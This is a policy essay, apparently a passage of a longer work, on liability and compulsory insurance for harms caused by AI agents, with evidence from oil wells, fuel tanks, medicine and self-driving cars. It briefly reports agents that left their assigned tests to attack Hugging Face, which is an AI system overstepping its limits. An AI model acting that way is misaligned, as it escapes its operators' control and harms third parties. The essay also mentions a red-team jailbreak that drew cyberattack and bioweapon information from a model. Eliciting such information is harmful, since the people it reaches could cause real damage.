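The institute's bill would make contracts that require others to indemnify a frontier developer unenforceable. The AI LEAD Act would strike out terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit a developer's liability. A complete ban would also rule out useful indemnities, where the operator can take precautions at little expense. An indemnity from a firm with $100,000 is worth at most $100,000, so a developer that is directly liable to victims still has reason to prevent larger losses. An arrangement in which only the small operator is liable to victims is more dangerous than an indemnity.

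### Open-weight models

The argument for making developers pay is weakest for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, alter and run. Such a developer has no contract with most operators and can't monitor them, offer them a discount for taking care, or take the model back. Its main chance to prevent harm comes before publication, when it decides what to release and how hard the safeguards will be to remove.

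A developer that publishes a model may earn very little from it. Suppose publication would be worth $50 million to users and would cause $10 million of harm to strangers, while the developer would make $2 million by selling related services. Society would gain $40 million, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $8 million by publishing, so it would keep the model private. With no liability, it would publish even if the harm were $200 million. Charging the operators would make more sense, because they choose the tasks and get most of the benefit, but many of them are hard to trace or have no money.

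The Future of Life Institute's compromise is to make the publisher strictly liable for five years, and only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from versions that others have altered. The AI LEAD Act excuses a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but only if the developer had not authorised or reasonably anticipated the change. Someone who publishes a model under a licence to modify it may find it hard to show that they did neither.

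Many open models also come from abroad. 葉 reports that the British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from China's Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. An American victim would struggle to collect damages in China. Under the AI LEAD Act, the victim could recover from the American operator instead. This would give operators a reason to prefer models whose developers can be made to pay.

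Weil accepts that liability cannot cover some effects of open models. For example, if publishing a model helps rivals catch up, and a leading laboratory then carelessly rushes out a product, the product's victims could not plausibly sue the company that published the model.

### What strict liability could cost

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, argued in February 2026 that strict liability can raise insurance costs for the people it protects, because compensating victims through lawsuits is expensive. Suppose other people's agents cause someone an average of $100 of harm a year. He could insure himself against this for $120. Compensating him through the courts costs $180, including lawyers and investigators, and developers add this to the price of the AI services he buys. He is then $60 a year worse off, unless strict liability also makes agents safer. The harm would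 have to fall by a third for him to break even, ignoring the cost of precautions.

The objection is strongest when victims and customers are the same people. Someone who buys no AI services and is injured by a stranger's agent does not pay the higher price. The objection also assumes that people can insure themselves against harm from agents, and few policies cover a lost place in a queue. But as agents spread, more potential victims will be customers, and the objection will get stronger.

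A more common complaint is that strict liability would stop useful work. Weil replies that it should slow a developer only when the expected damages approach the benefits, which is when society would want it to slow down. His argument holds if the developer can charge for most of the benefits, but it fails for open models, as in the example above, and for discoveries that other companies can copy. Weil himself says that liability won't lead companies to do enough safety research, because competitors also benefit from the results, so he suggests prizes and subsidies for it.

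Several Republican senators worry about losing ground to China. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. Weil points out that these developers would still be liable for harm in the countries with strict rules, but admits that a victim may be unable to collect from a company with no assets there.

Strict liability might give large companies an advantage over small ones. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* reports that the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, along with trade groups, warned that the liability provisions in an earlier California bill would stifle "Little Tech". But damages burden small firms less than most regulation does. A company that runs a hundredth as many equally safe agents can expect to pay a hundredth as much in damages, while an audit may cost it nearly as much as it costs a large company. The greater danger for a start-up is that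 a single $5 million judgment could close it. However, a start-up with almost no assets can take risks that a rich company would have to pay for. Exempting small firms would protect them from ruin but leave their victims with the loss.

### Immunity in exchange for audits

Some lawmakers would offer developers less liability if they agree to be more open. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls this the "carrot" approach to AI liability, in which developers receive immunity in return for audits and disclosure. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* finds that some states propose joint liability for developers and operators, while others offer protection to companies that follow a recognised framework for managing risk.

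Unlike lawsuits, audits can find a problem before anyone gets hurt, and they work on a company that could never pay the damages. Disclosure also produces the evidence that victims usually lack, although immunity then prevents them from using it. The main weakness, which Weil also sees in negligence law, is that a company that has met the conditions owes nothing for the harm that remains and has no reason to take precautions that the conditions leave out.

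Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed limited protection from liability for AI developers in the RISE Act of 2025, a bill before the U.S. Congress. Developers would qualify if they published *model cards* and *model specifications*, documents that describe what a system can do and how it should behave, according to Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. The protection would cover errors that arise when a learned professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses an AI product to serve clients. The bill would still allow claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation.

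The bill would keep the professional responsible to the client, which assumes that the professional can easily catch the model's mistakes. That is often true of a lawyer checking a citation, but much less so of a doctor who relies on a model to read a scan because it detects things she can't. If the developer could have prevented the mistake with $1 of extra training, immunity protects the company that should have paid for that training.

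ARI recommends more research into combining its approaches. A legislature could, for example, make developers strictly liable by default but require victims to prove carelessness if the developer passes regular audits. Developers would then have a reason to let auditors in, and victims could use the auditors' findings to prove their case.

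## Can compulsory insurance turn liability into a price paid in advance?

Strict liability has little effect on an operator whose assets are much smaller than the harm it could cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why. If an operator has $10 million and its agents have a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, perhaps by corrupting records that many hospitals share, the expected harm is $10 million a year. The operator's own expected loss is only $100,000 a year, because nobody can collect more than the $10 million it has.

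A safety measure that costs $1 million a year would halve the risk. It would save society $5 million a year but the operator only $50,000, so the operator doesn't buy it. The operator would also keep the agents running for a profit of $150,000 a year, although they would cost society $6 million even with the measure.

Under strict liability, the measure pays for itself only if the operator has about $200 million to lose. Under negligence, $100 million is enough, because an operator that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the measure removes the whole 1 per cent chance of paying instead of half of it. An operator with $10 million skips the measure under either rule. Shavell concludes that a lack of assets reduces care less under negligence than under strict liability, which counts against strict liability for medium-sized firms.

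The operator won't choose to buy insurance either. A fair premium for $1 billion of cover would be $10 million a year, and 99 per cent of that would cover losses the operator could not pay itself. In Shavell's model, even operators that dislike risk buy no cover if their assets are low enough. This is the economic argument for making insurance compulsory.

### What the insurer can see

Suppose the law requires the operator to carry $1 billion of cover. Leaving aside expenses and profit, an insurer that can check whether the safety measure is in place will charge $10 million without it and $5 million with it. The operator now saves $5 million in premiums by spending $1 million on the measure, so it buys the measure.

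| Operator's position | Yearly cost without the measure | With the measure | Does it buy the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $100,000 | $1.05 million | No |
| Full cover, insurer can see the measure | $10 million | $6 million | Yes |
| Full cover, insurer can't see the measure | $10 million | $11 million | No |

In the second row, the operator pays exactly what its agents cost society, so it runs them only if they are worth at least $6 million a year. It also pays every year, before any harm happens.

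In the third row, moral hazard returns. The insurer charges the same premium whether or not the operator takes the measure, so the measure saves the operator nothing. For cheaper precautions, this is worse than having no insurance. An uninsured operator would pay $40,000 to halve the risk, because it has $10 million at stake, but a fully insured one would pay nothing. A deductible, under which the operator pays the first part of any loss, helps only a little. The operator can't pay more than the $10 million it owns, so even the largest possible deductible restores an incentive of only $50,000. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) adds that paying the premium leaves the operator with even less to lose.

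The premium still affects how much operators use their agents, even when the insurer can't see whether they have taken a safety measure. An operator that has to pay $10 million a year to insure agents that earn it $150,000 a year will shut them down.

The state could instead require operators to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell finds that this can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers can't observe how much care operators take, because it doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to take care. When insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement works better than the best asset requirement. Both rules keep out some operators whose agents would be worth their full cost, such as a start-up that can't pay the premium until its agents have earned something. The best amount of compulsory cover may therefore be less than the whole possible harm.

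Insurance also can't fill gaps in the law, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a report about frontier models, argues that insurance probably won't work without liability. If the law let victims recover only a tenth of their losses, a fair premium in the example would be $1 million without the measure and $500,000 with it, so the measure would again cost more than it saved in premiums.

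### Do insurers make their customers more careful?

Compulsory insurance therefore depends on insurers finding out how careful their customers are and charging them accordingly. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers often do this, and so act much like regulators. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the methods they describe. Insurers inspect their customers, adjust premiums, refuse cover to those who won't take precautions and reject claims from those who broke the terms. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws.

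Insurers have reasons to want less risk, even though they sell protection from it. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid out for every accident that doesn't happen. Lower risk also lets it offer lower premiums and win customers.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). One of their objections is that an insurer that pays to discover a better precaution may not keep the benefit, because a rival that spent nothing on the research can offer the insurer's now safer customers a lower premium. They also say that a deductible is an absence of insurance, not a way of regulating anyone. The example supports this point, since the deductible could only restore the incentive that the policy had removed.

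Trout accepts that each side is right in some cases and tries to work out which. Insurers can make people more careful only if something else was already making them careless, such as a lack of assets, a race against competitors or overconfidence about rare disasters. He expects little improvement where a product harms its own buyers, because they can switch to another seller. Strangers can't put that pressure on an operator, so an insurer has more carelessness to correct.

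The insurer must also be able to do the job and have a reason to do it. Trout expects the best results from a specialist insurer with a few large customers, little competition and losses that come to light quickly. *Mutuals*, insurers owned by their policyholders, have the best record. Insurance looks less promising for everyday harms by agents, because an insurer with 10,000 small customers who run booking agents will not study each one closely.

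Trout thinks that insurers regulate better under strict liability than under negligence. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company's precautions with those of the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry could then lose money by discovering a better precaution, because courts might start to expect all its customers to take it. Under strict liability, the insurer gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

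Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which helps insurers price AI risk and would probably gain from compulsory insurance. He says he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it.

### The example of cyber insurance

Schwarcz has also applied his doubts to AI, in a paper with Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a meeting that the US Department of Homeland Security held in 2012 to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, then give discounts to companies that took them.

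The market grew, but insurers mostly didn't offer the discounts. They relied on long questionnaires, in which a company might report that it encrypted its data, but insurers couldn't tell from the answers whether it had done so properly. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A company that improved its security could therefore expect to pay about the same as before, like the operator in the third row of the table.

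*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains why cyber insurers learned so little. For years, American companies had to report few cyber incidents other than breaches of personal data. Criminals also kept changing their methods, and an unexpected surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 led insurers to double or triple many premiums. An insurer that asked for thorough inspections risked losing customers to a less demanding rival. After an incident, the lawyers whom insurers supplied sometimes protected the customer by not disclosing which safeguards had been in place, because victims could have used that information in court. As a result, insurers lost data they could have learned from.

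Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad for AI, except for self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and hard to hide. For other AI systems, they want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers to organise them.

Past claims may also mislead insurers because the causes of harm may change as models improve. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expect accidents caused by a lack of ability to become rarer, while harm from capable agents that pursue the wrong goals may increase. An insurer that looked only at last year's claims could lower its premiums just as a rare, large loss became more likely.

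Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they agree on some requirements, such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers require such controls, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which ones work best.

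Trout also defends crude premiums. A premium based on the size of a business still rises when the business does more, so it discourages excessive activity. But like a fee on tokens, it gives an operator no reason to buy the $2 ownership check that prevents most wrong deletions.

The two sides largely agree about disclosure. Trout also wants developers to be required to disclose their safeguards and incidents, because this would give insurers data and make it harder for lawyers to hide evidence.

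### Pricing an agent from its logs

Agents may be easier to observe than a company's network, because software can log every action they take. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to price insurance from these logs. It sets a price for each kind of task for each customer, based on what the agent does. It rejects a single price for each model because a deletion that is harmless in a test can be ruinous at a bank.

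Their software first sorts each action into a type, such as reading, writing, sending a message or deleting. It then scores the action on five points:

- how hard it is to undo
- how much it could affect
- how uncertain its effects are
- how late in the task it comes
- how clearly the agent caused the result

The first score multiplies the rest, so merely reading a file adds no risk. The software combines the scores for the whole task, giving extra weight to the riskiest actions, and turns the result into a probability that someone will make a claim. The insurer's expected payment is then

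*L = p · v · (1 − ρ) · E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]*

Here *p* is the probability of a claim and *S* is the size of the loss. *D* is the deductible, *C* is the most the policy will pay, *ρ* is the share of the remaining loss that the customer bears, and *v* reduces the payment when it is unclear whether the agent caused the loss. *E* is the average over possible loss sizes.

Suppose a file-clearing task has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $50,000 loss. The policy has a $5,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, the customer bears 10 per cent of the loss above the deductible, and *v* is 0.8. The expected payment is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $45,000, or $648. To set the premium, the insurer adds a percentage margin and a charge based on the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses.

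The operator can use the same calculation to decide when to stop an agent and ask a person. If a $50 review would halve the expected payment, it saves $324 and is worth doing. The price is based on logs of finished tasks, while the log of a task in progress can only be used to trigger a review or some other control.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks for four types of customer, and on 1,000 real runs by coding agents. In the simulation, a flat price for each product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 a task, while prices based on logs differed from it by $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a task and financial firms underpaid by as much as $55,000. Low-risk customers would then leave, and the insurer would have to raise the price for the riskier customers who stayed.

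Accurate prices alone did not reduce the largest losses. In the real coding runs, the average of the worst 5 per cent of losses fell by 72 per cent once the software also decided when to intervene. It called for a review in 18.8 per cent of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers that gave the same protection intervened in 51.3 per cent.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because there are no records of settled claims against agents to test the prices on. The "expected losses" in the comparison came from the method's own rules, so the $569 error shows that the prices follow the rules but doesn't show whether the rules predict real claims. Experts approved 295 of 300 sample labels, which suggests that the rules are sensible but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. When Xu and colleagues tested the risk score on 5,000 coding runs, it ranked a bad run as riskier than a good one about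 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

An insurer could also go bankrupt even if its prices were accurate. In the simulation, premiums covered claims and running costs 23.8 per cent of the time with a moderate charge for extreme losses. A heavy charge raised that to 79.8 per cent but put off more buyers.

If an insurer's customers all use the same model, one fault can lead to claims from all of them at once, and selling more policies does not reduce that risk. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a faulty update raises the average payment per customer from $100 to $10,000. The insurer would pay an average of $199 per customer per year over the long run, but in a bad year it would owe about 50 times that. Xu and colleagues suggest payment limits, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or public support for such failures.

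The method also works only for agents with a fixed kind of task and limited permissions. It excludes agents that explore freely or create new goals. An insurer could use it for a file-clearing agent, but not for agents like those that left their assigned tests to attack Hugging Face.

### What insurers sell

Some ordinary business policies may already cover harm by agents, even though they don't mention agents. According to Trout, a general liability policy may pay if an agent built into a physical product injures someone or damages property. A technology errors policy may pay if a carelessly built agent gives wrong information or makes a bad transaction. A few cyber policies may pay if an agent creates a security flaw. Courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour, so insurers can have to pay for risks they never charged for.

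Insurers have begun preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, drafted optional exclusions for generative AI for use from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet.

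If an exclusion removes a rich operator's cover, the operator must pay for the harm itself, so it has more reason to be careful. A poor operator has no more to lose than before, and its victims can no longer claim from an insurer.

Other companies, including the start-ups Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer, are selling cover made for AI. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, reports that underwriters at Lloyd's of London now back policies for losses from chatbot errors, and that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. But a performance guarantee protects the people who buy or use a model and does little for a stranger whom the model harms.

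Policies rarely cover very large losses. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for each underlying mistake, so if the limit is $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total. Trout adds that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover for the lawsuits they face.

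Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that cover for catastrophes caused by the most advanced models would cost 6 to 10 per cent of the policy's limit each year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 per cent for a typical cyber policy. He expects insurers to stop offering the catastrophe cover somewhere above $500 million. If an insurer did offer the $1 billion policy in the first example, it would cost $60 million to $100 million a year at his rates. An operator whose agents were worth $20 million a year would have to shut them down, even though with the safety measure they would cost society only $6 million. Making such insurance compulsory too early could therefore stop a lot of useful work.

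### Who should be made to insure, and with whom?

Trout thinks a broad mandate would achieve little. If many developers and operators had to carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would exclude the worst risks and make little effort to assess the rest. The largest companies would use *captives*, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, so the insurer would not be independent of the company it is supposed to check.

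He would apply the duty only to the few developers of the most advanced models. They would have to buy at least $2 billion of cover for a list of catastrophic risks from an independent insurer with a strong credit rating. Since ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell this, he wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they refused, the government could make the insurance industry set up a joint pool. The American nuclear industry has insurers of both kinds.

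In a mutual, every developer helps pay for the others' accidents, so each has a reason to want its rivals inspected. The mutual could also borrow its members' engineers, who understand the technology. Developers might not want competitors to examine their unreleased models, however. A mutual with five members also can't spread a loss very widely, so its main value would be the inspections.

Inspections may also matter more than money for the largest developers. Using company finances from mid-2025, Trout found that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover, but many start-ups probably couldn't. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. He thinks competition and overconfidence distort their decisions more than the prospect of bankruptcy does. An insurer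 is less likely to share that overconfidence, and can insist on safeguards before covering a developer.

Trout's plan would not address smaller harms. A start-up whose agent could destroy $50 million worth of hospital records would not have to buy insurance, although insurers could afford to cover a loss of that size.

Weil's version of the duty would also apply to developers, and he wants insurers, rather than private auditors, to inspect them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors, and Connecticut has passed a law to try a similar system. Weil objects that the developers would choose and pay their own auditors, so the most lenient auditors would get the most work. He compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose investments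 they rated. An insurer has less reason to be lenient because it has to pay the resulting claims.

Under Weil's plan, insurers could hire the same experts as auditors do. They would charge more for systems that are hard to assess, giving developers a reason to share information. Policies would normally last a year, but a major new training run or the release of a model's weights would require a new assessment. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay claims. Weil says the government could do this without judging which models are safe, though it would still need a rough idea of how much harm each developer could cause.

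But developers would choose their insurers too, and cyber insurers kept their inspections light for fear of losing customers. Trout says that the first prices for a new kind of risk tend to be high, but that insurers competing for customers and data might charge too little. For small, frequent harms, claims would soon correct this. For rare ones, an insurer could be careless for years without losing money. If it charged $5 million a year to cover a 1 per cent annual risk of a $1 billion loss, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of collecting $50 million over ten years without a claim.

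Weil accepts that insurers have no more at stake than auditors when a disaster is extremely unlikely and would cost more than they could pay. The insurer is then judgment-proof too. He would therefore keep public oversight of the most extreme risks, require insurers to publish their risk assessments, and make them liable for false ones.

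## Has making firms pay for harm reduced harm in other industries?

Nobody has measured whether liability or compulsory insurance makes the operators of AI agents more careful. The closest evidence comes from older industries where a legislature or court changed who pays for harm. Economists could then compare the affected firms with similar, unaffected ones.

### Oil producers that could not pay

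When an oil or gas well runs dry, its owner has to plug it, because an open well can pollute drinking water and leak methane. Many Texas producers used to go bankrupt and leave the plugging to the state. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies what happened when Texas made this harder.

A law passed in June 2001 led to a rule requiring every producer to have a bond, a kind of insurance that pays the state if the producer fails to clean up. The bonds were modest, starting at $25,000 for a producer with up to ten wells. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the premium on a producer's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs.

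Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so producers could not choose when to comply, and those with early months were much like those with late ones. Boomhower could therefore compare bonded and unbonded producers in the same month. Among the smallest 80 per cent of producers, output fell by about 5 per cent when the bond took effect. In the smallest fifth, 28 per cent left the industry that year, up from 16.5 per cent the year before, while producers in the largest fifth left at their usual rate.

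Harm fell much further than output. Departing producers left 65 per cent fewer unplugged wells for each site they had operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25 per cent, and blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 per cent.

The figures for harm are less certain than those for output, because they mainly compare Texas before and after the change. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated fall in blowouts was smaller, at 51 per cent. Many blowout records also don't clearly identify the producer, so he had to use statewide totals, which can't show whose behaviour changed.

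Some of the improvement came from better practices and some from the worst producers leaving. Both are gains under Shavell's theory, because a producer that can't pay for the harm it causes should not be drilling.

A producer can also avoid the cost of plugging a well by selling it to a firm that will never be able to pay. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, follows hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. NBER's summary of the paper, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that about 8 per cent of wells changed hands in a typical year, and that the least valuable ones tended to go to small firms. Five years after a sale, idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had not.

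Some of these sales have an innocent explanation. Small firms often have lower running costs, so they can keep a nearly exhausted well going for longer, and the wells they bought were more likely to stay in production. But lower running costs don't explain why wells that had stopped producing remained unplugged.

A Supreme Court decision made it possible to test the effect of reducing liability. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the court made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up after an insolvent subsidiary. Courts in some parts of the country had held parents responsible if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. After the decision, a parent was responsible in this way only if it had run the polluting site itself. Other parts of the country already had a similarly narrow rule, so Akey and Appel could use the plants there as a comparison in *The Limits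 of Limited Liability* (2021).

Akey and Appel studied the plants of 6,953 parent companies. They found that plants whose parents had gained protection put 5 to 9 per cent more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years than other plants did. These plants also made 15 to 17 per cent fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Their output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra waste came from taking less care rather than producing more. The increase came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.

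The subsidiaries remained liable throughout, so the study shows the effect of removing only one source of payment. Removing all liability might have a much larger effect. The study also measures pounds of waste, which may not correspond to the harm to people's health.

### Fuel tanks and the price of cover

The fuel-tank evidence isolates the effect of insurers' pricing. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that provided this cover at a price that didn't depend on the station's risk. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund in 1995, so stations there had to buy private insurance.

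*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003, using records of about 236,000 tanks. Owners in all three states had insurance cover, but after 1995 only those in Michigan could pay less for it by reducing their risk. A station with three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 a year in premiums by replacing them. Waiting a year would save only about $2,700, mostly in financing costs, so the station did better to replace them at once. Under a state fund, replacing the tanks would save the same station nothing on premiums, so it did better to wait.

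| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in every state, partly because federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to replace or upgrade old steel tanks. But they fell by 1.53 more per 100 sites in Michigan than in Illinois, a difference equal to 23 per cent of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this extra reduction amounted to more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

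Closures don't explain the difference, because Michigan's stations did not close any faster than those in Illinois. At sites that stayed open throughout, the average number of tanks more than 20 years old held steady in Michigan and rose in the other two states. This is consistent with Michigan's owners replacing old tanks to reduce their premiums.

The main weakness is that only one state changed its system, so something else that happened in Michigan around 1995 could explain part of the gap. Michigan also began with older tanks and more leaks, which left more room for improvement. Privately insured owners might also report fewer of their leaks, since a claim can raise their premiums. Yin and colleagues doubt this, because the fine for hiding a leak was $11,000 a day and buyers normally test the ground before buying a site.

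Tank insurers had an easier job than cyber insurers, who rarely rewarded firms for taking care. A tank's age is simple to check, and it predicts leaks well because steel corrodes.

### Toxic spills and small firms

In 1987, 27 American states held firms strictly liable for cleaning up toxic chemicals they spilled, and by 1995, 40 did. The other states required proof of negligence. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) compared injuries from spills across states and years.

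Strict liability appears harmful on a simple comparison, because states that had it suffered more than twice as many injuries as otherwise similar states. Alberini and Austin still found about 40 per cent more injuries under strict liability after allowing for permanent differences between states.

The paper argues that the simple comparison reverses cause and effect, because states with bad records were more likely to adopt strict liability. After correction for this, strict liability was associated with about half as many injuries, although other changes over the same years offset part of the fall. Among states that already had strict liability, injuries declined by about 10 per cent every five years.

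This result is weak evidence because it reverses when the method changes. The correction also relies partly on past spills and injuries to predict which states adopt strict liability. This makes it less reliable, because past spills probably predict later injuries for other reasons too, since dangerous plants tend to stay dangerous. The published version, Alberini and Austin (2002), again found that strict liability reduces the number and severity of spills.

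The results on firm size may matter more for AI. In states with strict liability, injuries rose with the number of small manufacturing plants but not large ones, whereas in states with negligence rules, they rose with the number of large plants. One explanation is that strict liability leads large firms to hand their riskiest work to small firms with few assets to lose.

Alberini and Austin give an example from 1973, when Allied Chemical contracted out production of the pesticide Kepone to a small company run by two of its former employees. The small company polluted Virginia's James River and was fined $3.8 million, but by then it was worth $32. Allied later paid a fine for its own discharges. They add in the published paper that strict liability did not necessarily increase the number of small firms, so existing ones may have taken on more of the dangerous work.

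An AI developer could do much the same by licensing its riskiest agents to an operator with almost no assets. This is a practical reason to keep the developer liable, even when the operator could prevent the harm more cheaply.

### Drivers and doctors

The evidence from roads is less favourable to insurance. Under the *no-fault* system that many American states adopted in the 1970s, each driver's own insurer pays for his injuries, and he can usually sue the other driver only if the harm is serious. Using data from all 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 1970 to 1998, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) estimated in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* that this reduction in liability raised road deaths by about 6 per cent.

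They also found that deaths rose as more drivers became insured, which they attribute to moral hazard. *On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, similarly links higher death rates to increases in the minimum cover that drivers must buy.

Compulsory insurance therefore seems to have made Texas oilfields safer but American roads more dangerous. A likely reason is that car insurers in those years could not tell how fast customers drove or whether they were tired, so premiums did little to reward day-to-day care. Insurers could much more easily see an oil producer's abandoned wells and rule violations.

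The no-fault result is disputed. States chose these laws for their own reasons, which makes the laws' effect hard to isolate, and some other studies found no effect on fatal accidents. In no-fault states, families can usually still sue over a death, so any extra deaths would have to come from drivers becoming less careful in general.

In medicine, one of the best-designed studies, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019), found no safety benefit from liability. It compared patients who could sue over negligent care with patients who could not. Under American military law, active-duty service members could not sue over care in a military hospital, but their families could, and everyone could sue a civilian hospital. The study also examined what happened when military hospitals closed and patients had to go elsewhere.

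When patients of military doctors could not sue, spending on their hospital care was about 5 per cent lower, and they did no worse on the study's measures. This suggests that the threat of lawsuits made doctors order more treatment without making patients safer. But Frakes and Gruber call their evidence only suggestive, and the military chain of command may keep these doctors careful even without lawsuits.

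By contrast, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022) that after five states capped malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, patient safety in those states' hospitals gradually got worse compared with other states.

If liability does make doctors more careful, the effect is probably small, because most patients harmed by negligent care never sue. Malpractice insurers have also tended to set premiums by specialty and location more than by a doctor's own record, so a careful surgeon may pay about as much as a careless one.

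### Self-driving cars

Among technologies with a long record of claims from strangers, self-driving cars are the most similar to AI agents. Waymo develops the software, runs the service and generally owns the cars, so anyone injured by a Waymo car knows which company to claim against.

*Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), by Luigi Di Lillo and other employees of Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compares insurance claims against Waymo's self-driving cars with those against human drivers. Waymo's cars drove 25.3 million miles and had nine claims for property damage and two for injury. Human drivers would have had about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance. The gap was nearly as large when Waymo's cars were compared only with recent human-driven cars, which often have features such as automatic braking.

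These figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars cause less harm, although two injury claims are too few for a precise estimate. But they aren't evidence that liability made the cars safer, because Waymo was liable for its crashes throughout and there was no similar fleet without liability to compare it with. Software doesn't get drunk or fall asleep, so it might be safer than people under any liability rule.

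Waymo could also lose its permits, and its rival Cruise's experience suggests that this threat may matter more than damages. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and in December 2024 Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. The settlement with the pedestrian was reportedly $8 million to $12 million.

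*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how large a damages award can be. In April 2019, a Florida driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, looked away from the road to find his phone. His car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. In August 2025, a federal jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third, about $43 million, and the driver for the rest. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which said it would appeal.

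The case cannot show whether such awards make cars safer. The verdict came more than six years after the crash, and Tesla had changed Autopilot many times in between. In December 2023, for example, after a long federal investigation, it recalled about two million cars to add stronger driver warnings. Measuring the verdict's effect would require comparing Tesla with a similar manufacturer that did not face the same lawsuits and regulators. The appeal also makes it harder for other companies to know what such a crash would cost them.

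### Which conditions hold for AI agents?

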